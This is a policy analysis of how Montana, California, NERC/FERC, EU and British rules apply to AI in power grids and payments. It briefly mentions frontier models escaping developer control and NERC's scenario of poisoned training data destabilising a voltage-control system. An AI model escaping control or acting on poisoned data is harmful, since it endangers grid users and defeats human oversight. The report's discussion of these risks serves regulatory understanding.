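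The infrastructure duty applies when a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework, an international standard or another recognised framework. This gives NIST's voluntary guidance some legal weight, although a company only has to consider it.

It is hard to tell which systems Montana's law treats as critical. The AI must use machine learning, which rules out ladder logic, and must make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in one. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) does not define that phrase. Colorado's 2024 AI law used it for decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job. If a Montana court read it the same way, software that reroutes power might not qualify, and the infrastructure duty would apply to almost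 nothing. A court would probably avoid that result, but the text doesn't settle the question.

The exemptions are broad. Four closely resemble the AI Act's filter, including those for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. Montana also exempts antifraud and cybersecurity technology, so a card-fraud model would be outside the law even if a payment centre counted as critical infrastructure. Another exemption covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or make recommendations, provided it has an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. A control-room assistant built on a large language model could easily meet that condition and still give bad advice about a substation.

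If the duty does apply, it asks for very little:

- The company develops the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline. It can therefore put the AI in control first and think about the risks later.
- The law doesn't expressly require the company to follow the policy, test it, update it or show it to anyone.
- A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. The text doesn't say that the plan has to discuss AI, so a utility might argue that its existing cybersecurity plan is enough.
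- The act names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty.

The drafting is also careless in places. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) refers to "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation.

The bill originally introduced in the Montana Legislature was much stricter. It covered any AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, and required the deployer to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also had to review and test its policy every year and have a fallback to keep the facility running without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement, leaving only the policy.

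The yearly review might have been the greater loss, because an annual test of the fallback would probably have caught the problem in the previous section's example, where the company retired its independent backup. Under the enacted version, the company could write a policy that relies on the backup, remove the backup two years later and leave the policy unchanged.

The rest of the act could also make it harder for Montana to add stricter rules. Its limits cover regulations, permits and administrative practices as well as laws, so a state utility regulator that wanted to restrict a certain kind of grid AI might have to show that the restriction was narrowly tailored. The act lists a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling interest, which would help the regulator defend requiring one. It doesn't list a shutdown switch, but the list isn't exhaustive.

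### Other states and laws on frontier developers

*California Senate Bill SB833* (2025), as amended that March, proposed human oversight of automated decision systems in critical infrastructure. Its sponsor placed it in the part of the state's code that covers state government, so it was probably aimed more at public agencies than at private utilities.

California's better-known law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. When a utility buys a tool built on one of these models, those duties stay with the developer. The utility may find the published information useful, but it won't learn from it whether the model works well in its own control room. Most load forecasts and fraud scores come from models far too small to count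 as frontier models.

SB 53 also covers only a narrow set of disasters. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The frontier model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A blackout could easily cause $1 billion in damage, but one caused by an ordinary forecasting mistake would not fit any of these categories.

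A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar focus. It would require certain powerful AI systems to support throttling, suspension and shutdown, and its $500 million revenue threshold would probably limit it to major developers and system builders, according to TechTarget. This would revive something like Montana's abandoned shutdown requirement, but for developers rather than infrastructure operators. If a developer suspended a model that a grid tool relied on, the utility would need another way to do the job. The original Montana bill addressed that need, which a developer's kill switch doesn't meet.

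### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. *Understanding the "Big Beautiful Bill's" Impact on AI Liabilities* (Burt, 2025) predicted that the ban would be a huge setback for state regulation but would change companies' liabilities less than it seemed, because existing federal laws would still apply. The Senate removed the ban before the bill became law that July.

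In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Montana's duty and SB 53 remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

An override would matter fairly little to infrastructure operators. It could remove Montana's policy requirement, which is easy to satisfy, but federal rules for banks and the bulk power system would continue. It would matter more if other states were planning to pass something like Montana's original bill.

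### The same grid tool in four places

Suppose the distribution company from the previous section has installed the switching update, so its outage tool now reroutes power without waiting for staff. Whether an AI-specific rule applies depends on where the company is.

| Place | Does an AI-specific rule reach the tool? | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU country | Probably, if the company is a critical entity and the tool has a safety function | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027, with an exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly |
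| Montana | Possibly, if rerouting power is a "consequential decision" and the site counts as critical infrastructure | A risk management policy at some point after deployment, or a plan prepared under federal requirements |
| US state with no similar law | No, although a frontier-developer law may cover the maker of a model inside the tool | Nothing from the power company |
| Britain | Not yet, although the new clause could reach the model's developer | Nothing from the power company |

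In December 2026, then, Montana is the only one of the four places where an AI-specific safety duty could already apply to the tool. The EU's duties are far more demanding, but they don't start for another year. If the tool still only sent warnings, such a duty probably wouldn't apply in any of the four, because the European Commission's draft excludes outage warnings and Montana's duty applies only if the AI controls the facility.

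Montana's exemption for federal plans may also help this company less than a larger one. A company that runs only local lines may fall outside the NERC CIP standards and have no federal cybersecurity plan. It would then have to write the AI policy itself, with fewer federal rules to make up for a poor one.

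## Power grids: reliability and cybersecurity rules

When a North American transmission company installs an AI tool in its control room, the tool comes under a large set of mandatory standards for operating the high-voltage grid and protecting its computers. These standards apply to equipment according to its potential effect on the grid, and they contain very little about whether a model's answers are correct.

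### Who writes and enforces the standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the reliability and cybersecurity standards for the power grid. In the United States, they become binding when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Either body can enforce them, and six regional organisations do most of the day-to-day monitoring. About 1,673 US companies must comply with the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, according to the order that approved the newest cybersecurity standard (FERC, 2026). Auditors visit periodically and rely on each company's own documents to decide whether it has complied.

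The statute behind these rules excludes local distribution, so they would mostly not apply to the local company with the outage tool. Suppose instead that a transmission operator, which runs high-voltage lines across a region, buys the same tool.

Two groups of standards then matter. The CIP standards cover cybersecurity, and the operating standards cover balancing supply and demand, monitoring the grid and training its operators. AI suppliers tend to talk about the CIP standards, but the operating standards have more to do with whether a tool works.

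### The 15-minute test

The main CIP duties depend on a definition in NERC's glossary. It covers any programmable device whose loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs for reliable operation. The 15 minutes start when the device fails to do its job or does it wrongly, which may be long after an attacker gained access.

A tool that an intruder could use to open circuit breakers is in scope even if operators could manage without it, because the test covers misuse as well as loss. Companies also have to ignore redundancy in the affected equipment, so a tool that could trip one line stays in scope even if a second line would carry the power. By contrast, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, an independent backup can help keep a system out of the high-risk category.

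The company then grades its systems by how much harm their loss, compromise or misuse could do to the grid, as FERC (2026) explains in approving CIP-002-8, the latest version of the CIP-002 standard. Under the standard, as reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, the company must identify the high-impact and medium-impact systems at each of its control centres, substations, power plants and restoration facilities. The largest control centres have high-impact systems. Medium-impact systems include those at major substations and those that could affect at least 1,500 MW of generation at a single plant. Everything else in scope is low impact.

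CIP-002 requires a list of the sites that contain low-impact systems, but not a list of the systems themselves. An AI tool at a small power plant could therefore be subject to the standards without being named in any inventory they require.

A plant owner could also meet the 1,500 MW threshold unintentionally by installing an AI optimiser. Owners of large plants can keep their systems in the low-impact grade by giving each generating unit separate controls, so that no single system can affect the whole plant. An optimiser that adjusts all the units may create the shared system that the separation was meant to avoid.

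### A day-ahead forecast

A model that predicts tomorrow's demand would normally fail the 15-minute test because its effect on the grid, though it could be large, would come too slowly to meet the definition. If the model crashes this morning, the operator can use another forecast or yesterday's figures. A badly wrong forecast would not cause a shortage until tomorrow evening.

The forecast can still come under CIP because of where it runs. If the company puts it on a server inside the same protected network as its control system, many of the same controls apply, since an attacker could use the server to reach the control system. Those controls probably don't apply if the forecast runs in an office network or a vendor's cloud. But a forecast of the next five minutes that feeds straight into automatic dispatch would probably be in scope wherever it ran.

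The operating standards apply to the day-ahead forecast indirectly. TOP-002 requires the organisation that balances a region's supply and demand to have a next-day plan that addresses expected demand, but it does not specify how accurate the forecast must be. BAL-001 requires the same organisation to keep its imbalance within limits and to correct certain large deviations within 30 consecutive minutes.

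BAL-001 is therefore the closest thing to a rule against bad forecasts. It applies to any forecasting method, and a company that repeatedly misses the limits can't blame its software. But an operator with plenty of reserve power can meet the limits despite a poor forecast, at its customers' expense, and would miss them only when the reserves ran out.

### A tool that switches power lines

The version of the outage tool that carries out the switching itself clearly meets the 15-minute test, because a wrong command could open a breaker in less than a second. In a large control centre, the tool would probably be a high-impact system.

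The version that only recommends switching is harder to classify, because a company could argue that it can't cause harm until an operator acts. However, NERC's definition makes no exception for tools that rely on a person to act, and its guidance on CIP-002 lists operators' awareness of the grid among the services these systems support. If operators normally follow a recommendation within a few minutes, a false one could lead to a wrong switching action well inside the limit. A cautious company would therefore include both versions.

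Once the tool is in scope and in use, several standards apply to it or to the people around it.

| Standard | What the company must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PER-003 and PER-005 | Staff the control room with certified operators, train them, and verify their ability to do new or changed tasks within six months | Any specific training in recognising a wrong AI recommendation |
| TOP-001 | Assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or generator failed | A new assessment before each action by the tool |
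| TOP-010 | Set criteria for the quality of the data and analysis in those assessments, and deal with problems | A minimum accuracy, and tools that do not feed the assessments |
| CIP-005 and CIP-007 | Control remote access, manage accounts, close unneeded network ports and install security patches | Mistakes by a model that nobody has attacked |
| CIP-010 | Record how the system is configured, authorise changes and check that security controls still work | Whether the model's output is as good as before |

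A further standard, CIP-013, covers cybersecurity risk from suppliers.

The staffing rules are better suited to a tool that recommends actions than to one that takes them. They are based on the assumption that a trained person operates the grid, and they require that person to be present, but they don't specify what the person must be able to stop. Under PER-005, a company could also introduce the tool in January and take until June to check that its operators can handle the changed task.

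The 30-minute cycle has a similar weakness. An AI tool could switch several lines between two assessments, leaving the earlier one out of date. TOP-001 requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, but a sensible company would also run one before every automatic action, or at least after it. The company still has to keep the grid within its limits, so if the tool overloads a line, the company is responsible and can't pass that duty to the vendor.

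TOP-010 is a partial exception, because these standards generally don't cover model error. If the AI is part of the real-time assessment, the company must have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis, a way to show operators that quality, and a procedure for when it is poor. Under this rule, an engineer could require daily checks of predictions against what happened. But the company chooses the criteria, and it could satisfy an auditor with ones designed for conventional grid software, such as whether the calculation finished and produced a solution. A neural network nearly always produces an answer, even for conditions absent from its training data.

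### When the vendor updates the model

CIP-010 should catch a changed model. For medium- and high-impact systems, the company must keep a baseline record of the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Before making a change that departs from the baseline, it must authorise the change and determine which security controls could be affected. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change first where technically feasible.

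This process catches the change when a vendor replaces version 4.1 of the tool with version 4.2. But a vendor may be able to retrain the model and send a new file of parameters without changing the program's version number. It may also replace a model that runs in its own cloud. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that such an update can change the tool's behaviour without changing the baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect it. Ampyx sells advice on this to power companies and has a reason to emphasise the problem, but the argument follows fairly directly from what the baseline contains.

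Even when a change goes through CIP-010, the check covers only security. The company confirms that the new version hasn't opened a port or disabled a log, but it doesn't have to confirm that the tool still recommends the right breaker.

Drift is further out of reach, because there is no change for the process to examine.

FERC approved revised versions of 11 CIP standards, including CIP-010, in March 2026. FERC (2026) describes NERC's plan to broaden change management beyond a fixed baseline to accommodate virtualisation, in which software versions of computers share hardware and may move between servers. But a company could also use the extra flexibility to treat a new set of model parameters as a change that needs approval. The implementation plan makes the revised standards mandatory at the start of the first calendar quarter after the order has been in effect for 24 months, which should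 be July 2028. Companies can adopt them earlier.

The same revisions let a company skip certain security requirements that its system cannot meet, provided it uses an equally effective alternative. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves this exception without oversight, so it ordered NERC to develop criteria, mandatory reporting and an annual summary. A sealed AI appliance might qualify if it could not support a required security setting. A tool would not qualify merely because nobody can explain how its model reaches a recommendation, since the CIP standards do not require such an explanation.

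### Most grid technology is outside the stricter grades

Baselines, change approval and most other detailed duties apply only to medium- and high-impact systems. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the standards still fit the risks, found that most of the operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance power now falls outside those two categories. The share inside them has been shrinking for a decade. NERC gives no percentage, and one of its vice presidents, quoted by the American Public Power Association, called the share outside, more mildly, "a growing portion".

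This is because the grid has changed more than the grades have. A few large power stations used to supply most of the electricity. Now thousands of wind, solar and battery sites, each too small to count as medium impact, supply a growing share. Outside firms operate or maintain a lot of these sites remotely, and NERC does not regulate many of those firms.

In March 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11, a new standard for low-impact systems that requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. It is meant to stop a coordinated attack on many small sites at once. Two individual commenters objected that detecting an intruder is of limited use without a duty to respond, but FERC considered it enough for now that companies must already have an incident response plan. NERC acknowledges that many basic controls will remain optional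 at low-impact sites under the new standard, and it lists configuration and patch management among the areas to revisit.

NERC reports that cloud systems in grid operations are appearing mainly in data analysis, AI, security tools, controls for solar, wind and battery sites, and local distribution. The last two, where companies are likely to use AI, are largely where CIP coverage is thinnest. A firm that runs 300 solar and battery sites could control them all with one cloud-based AI model, and each site might count as low impact or not be covered by the standards at all.

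NERC and FERC worry about an attacker who takes over many small sites and controls them together. A faulty model could have the same effect without an attacker. If it misread a drop in frequency and instructed all 300 batteries to charge instead of discharge, the grid would lose their power all at once. Authentication and intrusion monitoring would not help, because every command would come from an authorized user over a secure connection.

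### What NERC and FERC have done about AI

NERC's early statements on AI were mostly hopeful. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, listed possible uses of AI ranging from demand forecasts to voltage control and restoring power after a blackout. NERC called this view preliminary, and a footnote lists a 2016 slide deck and some AI-generated information among the sources.

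One of NERC's suggestions was that AI, rather than people, could adjust protection settings, which determine when equipment disconnects itself in a fault. Another was that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. Both could relieve a shortage of skilled staff. But protection settings are the independent backup that makes other grid software relatively safe, and inexperienced operators are less likely than senior ones to notice a bad recommendation. NERC said it would also monitor the risks of AI, such as higher power demand and cybersecurity.

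In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It moved the discussion from what AI might do for the industry to its use in control rooms. The paper is not binding, and no AI-specific reliability standard for control-room tools has followed.

The roadmap was a chance to revisit the question. NERC set out to evaluate the CIP standards against emerging risks, and it lists AI as one of them in its July 2026 presentation of the roadmap, hosted by Texas RE (2026), the regional body that monitors compliance in most of Texas. NERC had also cited the roadmap's coverage of AI and other new technology when it opposed a separate study of threats to low-impact systems. FERC agreed that the work under way was sufficient and did not order the study.

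NERC ranked AI 21st of the 22 risks it assessed in full. Only the risk that regulation lags behind innovation ranked lower. NERC defined the AI risk as an attack in which someone poisons the data used to train a model. In its example, poisoned data makes an automatic voltage system repeatedly adjust several transformers up and down until the grid becomes unstable and customers lose power.

NERC's scenario would be almost the same if the model had learned from bad data by accident. NERC described an attack because the roadmap reviews security standards, and security reviews start from an adversary. The low ranking is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI in the control room is. NERC itself describes the scores as rough categories, and it gave AI a low likelihood (2.25 out of 5) partly because some criteria give higher scores to threats with documented past attacks. Few attackers had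 a grid AI to poison in the years the assessment covered.

NERC also proposes little to address attacks on AI. It compared each risk with 16 types of improved control, and for attacks on AI it marked only better incident response playbooks. It did not mark change management, which could reveal a tampered model, or supplier risk controls, which might keep one from arriving. None of the roadmap's recommendations is specifically about AI.

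Cloud computing has had more attention than AI, and some AI rules may arrive through cloud rules. NERC recommended raising its project on cloud services from medium to high priority. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a possible restructuring of the CIP standards around security objectives. The current standards largely reflect the operational technology of two decades ago. The restructuring would make it easier for a grid company to put an AI service in the cloud without breaking a rule written for physical servers, and it would leave more to the company's judgment.

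The regional bodies have meanwhile relied on education. In March 2026, Texas RE gave companies a talk on the main kinds of AI model, examples from grid operations and ways to reduce the risks (Texas RE, 2026).

The new mandatory standards that people associate with AI concern the effect of data centres on the grid. In July 2026 FERC directed NERC to file reliability standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, submitted separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These proposals cover data centres as customers that use a great deal of electricity and might disconnect suddenly. They would not require a grid operator to test the AI in its own control room.

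### What operators have disclosed

Grid companies publish much more about what AI could do for them than about how well it has worked. Utility Dive quotes an executive at the Electric Power Research Institute saying that utility leaders once sceptical of AI now use it in "innovative projects". The projects below differ a lot in how close they come to controlling equipment.

PJM (2024) gave one of the more restrained accounts, in a paper for an engineering conference. It listed five needs the company would have to meet to deploy and sustain AI, and four lessons from its experiments, and concluded that the technology's potential would "not be fully realized overnight". The paper gives some indication of what a large operator found difficult, but an account of experiments can't show how AI performs in routine operation.

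California's grid operator began a pilot of Genie, a generative AI product from Open Access Technology International, in 2025. MIT Technology Review reported that July that the operator would use it to analyse reports of power plants and lines that are out of service, which engineers had been searching by hand for keywords. Because a tool like this informs people but doesn't control equipment, it would probably not meet the 15-minute test. But if it wrongly dismissed a report, operators could be left with a false picture of the grid.

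The clearest performance figures come from power plants. Vistra, a Texas electricity generator, built a neural network with the consultancy McKinsey that recommends settings to plant operators every 30 minutes to save fuel. McKinsey reported an efficiency gain of about 2% at one plant after three months, and about 1% on average when Vistra extended the tool to dozens of other generating units. Those savings are worthwhile for a fuel-burning plant, but McKinsey was reporting on a tool it helped build, and its figures measure fuel saved rather than how often the model gave a bad recommendation. The main disclosed check is that operators decide whether to follow the advice.

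That arrangement is also the safest in these examples, but it limits what they can show about AI that acts alone. A plant that ignores a poor recommendation burns slightly more fuel. A transmission operator using an automatic switching tool would need evidence of how it performs in rare and dangerous conditions, which a three-month average does not provide.

### Europe's cybersecurity code for electricity

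The EU's counterpart to the CIP standards is Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, in force since June 2024. It is a network code, a set of detailed rules under EU electricity law, and covers the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows. National authorities identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies using an index of how much a cyberattack on each could disrupt those flows. High-impact companies must apply minimum security controls, and critical-impact companies must also apply advanced ones. Authorities and companies repeat their risk assessments every three years.

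The code can cover an AI forecasting or switching tool if a company uses it in a process where an attack would do enough damage.

The code leaves out ordinary model failure because the European Commission wrote it under a power to make rules on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows, one of the subjects on which EU electricity law allows network codes. The code therefore covers threats to digital systems and their effects on the grid. An intruder corrupting the data behind a wind forecast is a cybersecurity problem, but the code's controls don't apply to engineering problems, such as a forecast that is wrong because the model wasn't trained on similar storms.

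Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, an older regulation on system operation, covers some of that engineering. It requires transmission operators to check in real time that the network could survive the loss of a component, and to train and certify control-room staff. These duties resemble NERC's operating standards, and their main weakness is the same: they regulate the state of the grid and the competence of the staff but set no tests for a learned model.

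The Commission's draft guidelines leave the imbalance forecast out of the AI Act's high-risk category, so the Act would not fill this gap. A European transmission operator would have to protect the forecast from hackers and keep the grid stable if the forecast failed, but no EU rule would specifically require anyone to test its accuracy.

### Ofgem's guidance in Britain

In May 2025 Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector, which sets out good practice on governance, risk management and staff competence. The guidance is for companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and its aims are safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability.

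Because Ofgem's guidance is about AI rather than attackers, a company can apply it to a forecast that has drifted or a recommendation that was wrong. The European code and the CIP standards offer little help with either. But the guidance creates no new obligations, so a network company that ignores it breaks no rule unless the same conduct also breaches its licence, the cybersecurity regulations or safety law.

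The guidance could still have some influence after an accident, because Ofgem could ask a company to justify installing a switching tool without the recommended checks. Before an accident, the guidance's effect depends on whether Ofgem asks companies how they follow it and whether the engineers who buy the software have read it.

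## Payments: operational resilience, model validation and fraud rules

Grid rules rarely require anyone to check whether a model's answers are right, but bank supervisors have asked banks about the accuracy of their models since at least 2011. But payments also pass through firms that are not banks, and in April 2026 US supervisors announced that they would no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance on models.

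### One card payment

Suppose a customer in Lyon buys a pair of shoes online for €80. AI could affect the payment at four points.

| Stage | What AI may do | Who runs it | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Screen the order and choose the route most likely to succeed | The shop's payment processor | DORA and payment services law if the processor is a licensed payment institution, otherwise mostly contracts |
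| Request for approval | Add a risk score | The card network | Central-bank oversight, and DORA through the banks' contracts |
| Decision | Approve, refuse or ask for more proof | The customer's bank | Payment services law and DORA |
| Clearing and settlement | Spot unusual flows and forecast how much cash each bank needs | The network and the settlement system | Central-bank oversight |

The customer's bank makes the decision, but it may rely heavily on the network's score. The network sees payments from thousands of banks, so it can notice when criminals are testing stolen cards at a particular shop. The bank probably can't see how the network calculated the score, but it has to answer to the customer for the result.

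An instant bank transfer skips the card network and leaves less time for fraud checks. In the EU, the money must arrive within ten seconds, so the sending bank must score the payment for fraud risk before sending it. Money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. EU law now requires banks to check their customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of checking names during each instant transfer.

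### What DORA requires

DORA has applied since January 2025 to about 20 types of financial firm, including banks, payment institutions and electronic money institutions. It makes the board responsible for technology risk. Most firms must keep an inventory of their systems, assess the risk of each major change, watch for anomalies, and test their plans for keeping important services running. The smallest firms follow simpler rules.

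These duties apply whether or not a system uses AI. A fraud model belongs in the inventory because the firm can't approve payments safely without it. When the vendor sends a new version, the firm has to record, test, approve and verify the change. A retrained model should count as a change too, though a grid company could miss it if it looked only for a new software version number.

DORA is much less specific about whether the model works well. A firm could test that a new version runs, handles the load and resists tampering without measuring how many legitimate payments it refuses. Gradual loss of accuracy is also hard to fit into DORA's definition of an incident, which covers only events that compromise the security of the firm's systems. A careful firm would treat poor accuracy as a technology risk anyway, and a supervisor might agree, but DORA sets no maximum error rate.

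DORA's list of financial firms leaves out card schemes, operators of payment systems, and companies that only process payments for others. The recitals treat companies that process payments or run payment infrastructure as technology suppliers, except for central banks that run their own systems. A bank therefore has to assess the card network as a supplier, put certain terms in the contract, and plan how it would stop using the network. A small bank has little power to negotiate with Visa or Mastercard, and its customers would notice if it stopped using both.

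Britain's operational resilience rules cover banks and payment institutions. A firm must identify its important services, set the maximum tolerable disruption to each, and stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. The rules apply to an AI failure whatever its cause. But firms usually express the limit as a length of time, so a model that wrongly refuses 2% of payments for a month might never breach it.

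### How central banks oversee payment systems

Central banks fill part of the gap that DORA leaves. They oversee the payment system as a whole, whereas supervision covers individual firms. The international standards, which date from 2012, include a target for critical systems to resume within two hours of a disruption and to finish settlement by the end of the day.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a binding regulation for systemically important payment systems, one of which is Mastercard's European clearing system. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks also assess card schemes and digital wallets under a separate framework, which is a policy rather than a regulation. In Britain, the Bank of England supervises systems that the Treasury has recognised, including Visa Europe and Mastercard Europe. The US Federal Reserve oversees a few designated payment utilities, but these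 don't include the card networks. US bank regulators can examine some of the services that processors and networks perform for banks.

Payment system overseers traditionally collect periodic reports, assess the operator against standards and discuss the results. Three advisers writing for OMFIF say this information is sampled and out of date by the time the overseer sees it. They want central banks to use machine learning on live payment data to spot queues, settlement delays and unusual volumes as they happen.

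This would help with a kind of failure that the two-hour target misses. If a network's fraud scoring started blocking good payments in one country, the network would still be running, with no outage to recover from. An overseer with live data might notice within the hour, rather than in the next quarter's figures. The advisers work in this field and have an interest in the idea, but they acknowledge that the overseer's models would also drift and need validation.

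### Model validation in the United States

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks were expected to have someone other than a model's developers check whether its design made sense, whether it kept working as conditions changed, and how its outputs compared with actual outcomes. They were also expected to review each model at least once a year, and to validate models they bought as well as those they built.

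For a fraud score, the third part means comparing scores with the payments that customers later disputed. This is hard because a bank never finds out whether most of the payments it refused were fraudulent. A model could refuse good customers for years and still have an excellent record on approved payments. One solution is to let through a small random sample of the payments the model would have refused, though the bank will lose some money to fraud.

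On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, also known as SR 26-2, keeps the three parts and the principle that objective experts should challenge the model. It still expects banks to validate vendors' products, even when the vendor won't disclose the code or data. But it is looser in several ways:

- It has no yearly review. The timing of validation depends on the model and its use.
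- A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it, with extra controls.
- It is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can matter to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models.
- Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

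The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. Many will probably keep their validation teams, because a bad fraud model costs them money even if examiners don't ask about it.

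In a footnote, SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a conventional neural network that scores card payments but not to a language model that writes up suspicious ones. It also excludes simple deterministic rules, so a rule that blocks every payment above $5,000 from a new phone isn't a "model", although it could stop just as many legitimate customers as a neural network.

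According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, but they do not appear to have done so by early December. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners, which mainly covers generative and agentic systems and lists payments and fraud detection among their uses. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The OCC suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure and how much authority it has, rather than by its technical sophistication. By that measure, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

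The OCC's approach makes more sense for payments than the definition in SR 26-2, but it requires less of banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards. The framework describes what examiners might ask.

Other supervisors cover some of the remaining firms. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Credit unions have a separate federal regulator, and the GAO, the congressional watchdog, says that regulator's guidance on models is limited in scope and detail.

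Neither version of the guidance applies directly to a processor or card network outside a banking organisation. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government to clarify how the guidance applied to non-banks and service providers. SR 26-2 discusses vendors only as suppliers whose products a bank should validate. Hundreds of banks could therefore each check a network's fraud score without being able to see how it works, while no model guidance calls for the network itself to have the score checked.

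### British expectations for models

Britain's guidance on models is stricter but also applies to a small group. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has expected the banks it covers to follow five principles. These include keeping an inventory of models, making a senior manager accountable and having models independently validated. The guidance covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which leaves out payment institutions and most small banks.

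Unlike the US guidance, the British principles do not exclude generative AI. The regulator also asks banks to consider applying the principles to complex deterministic rules that have a material effect on decisions. A large British bank should consider validating its equivalent of the $5,000 rule if it belongs to a complex set of rules, although an American bank does not need to.

### How the law encourages automated fraud checks

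The AI Act leaves ordinary fraud scoring outside its high-risk category, but since September 2019 EU payment law has required banks and payment institutions to have mechanisms that can detect unauthorised or fraudulent payments. These must consider at least the payment amount, known fraud patterns, signs of malware and lists of stolen login details. A firm could use fixed rules instead of AI, but a firm that handles millions of payments a day could not rely on people alone.

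The same rules reward firms for doing it well. A customer normally has to prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a phone, to pay online. The firm can skip this if it analyses the risk of each payment in real time and keeps its fraud rate low enough. For online card payments, the limits are:

| Payment up to | Maximum fraud rate, by value |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
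| €500 | 0.01% |

The customer in Lyon could therefore buy the €80 shoes without confirming the payment on a phone, provided the firm's fraud rate is no more than 0.13% and nothing about the payment looks unusual. Shops prefer this because some customers abandon the purchase when asked for more proof of identity, so a better fraud model can lead directly to more sales.

A firm that uses this exemption must have its method, model and fraud rates audited every year, by an external auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that. This is the closest thing in EU payment law to mandatory model validation, although it comes from a rule about customer authentication. But the test is how much fraud gets through, so a firm can meet it by refusing many legitimate payments.

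Liability has a similar effect. Banks generally have to refund payments the customer didn't authorise. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. British banks can delay a suspicious transfer for up to four working days while they investigate. In November 2025, negotiators reached a deal on the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, which is also due to make firms liable for some losses if their fraud prevention is inadequate.

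In the United States, private bodies set some of the requirements. Nacha, which writes the rules for direct deposits and bank-to-bank debits, began requiring risk-based fraud monitoring in March 2026 and extended the requirement to smaller participants that summer.

All these measures make missed fraud expensive. When a bank wrongly refuses a payment, it loses a fee and may annoy the customer, while the shop loses the sale. EU law generally entitles the customer to be told about the refusal and, if possible, the reason, but it doesn't limit how often a bank can wrongly refuse payments.

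### How many good payments get stopped

Fraud is rare, so even a very accurate model stops more good payments than bad ones. Suppose a firm handles 10 million payments a day and 0.02% of them, or 2,000, are fraudulent. The detection rate is the share of fraudulent payments the model stops. The false-positive rate is the share of *good* payments it stops. If the model has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%:

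- Fraud stopped: 2,000 × 90% = 1,800
- Fraud missed: 2,000 − 1,800 = 200
- Good payments stopped: 9,998,000 × 0.5% = 49,990

The model classifies 99.5% of payments correctly, but it stops nearly 28 good payments for each fraud it catches. A model that approved every payment would be correct 99.98% of the time while catching no fraud, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

If the firm raises the score at which it refuses a payment, it blocks fewer legitimate payments but misses more fraud. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

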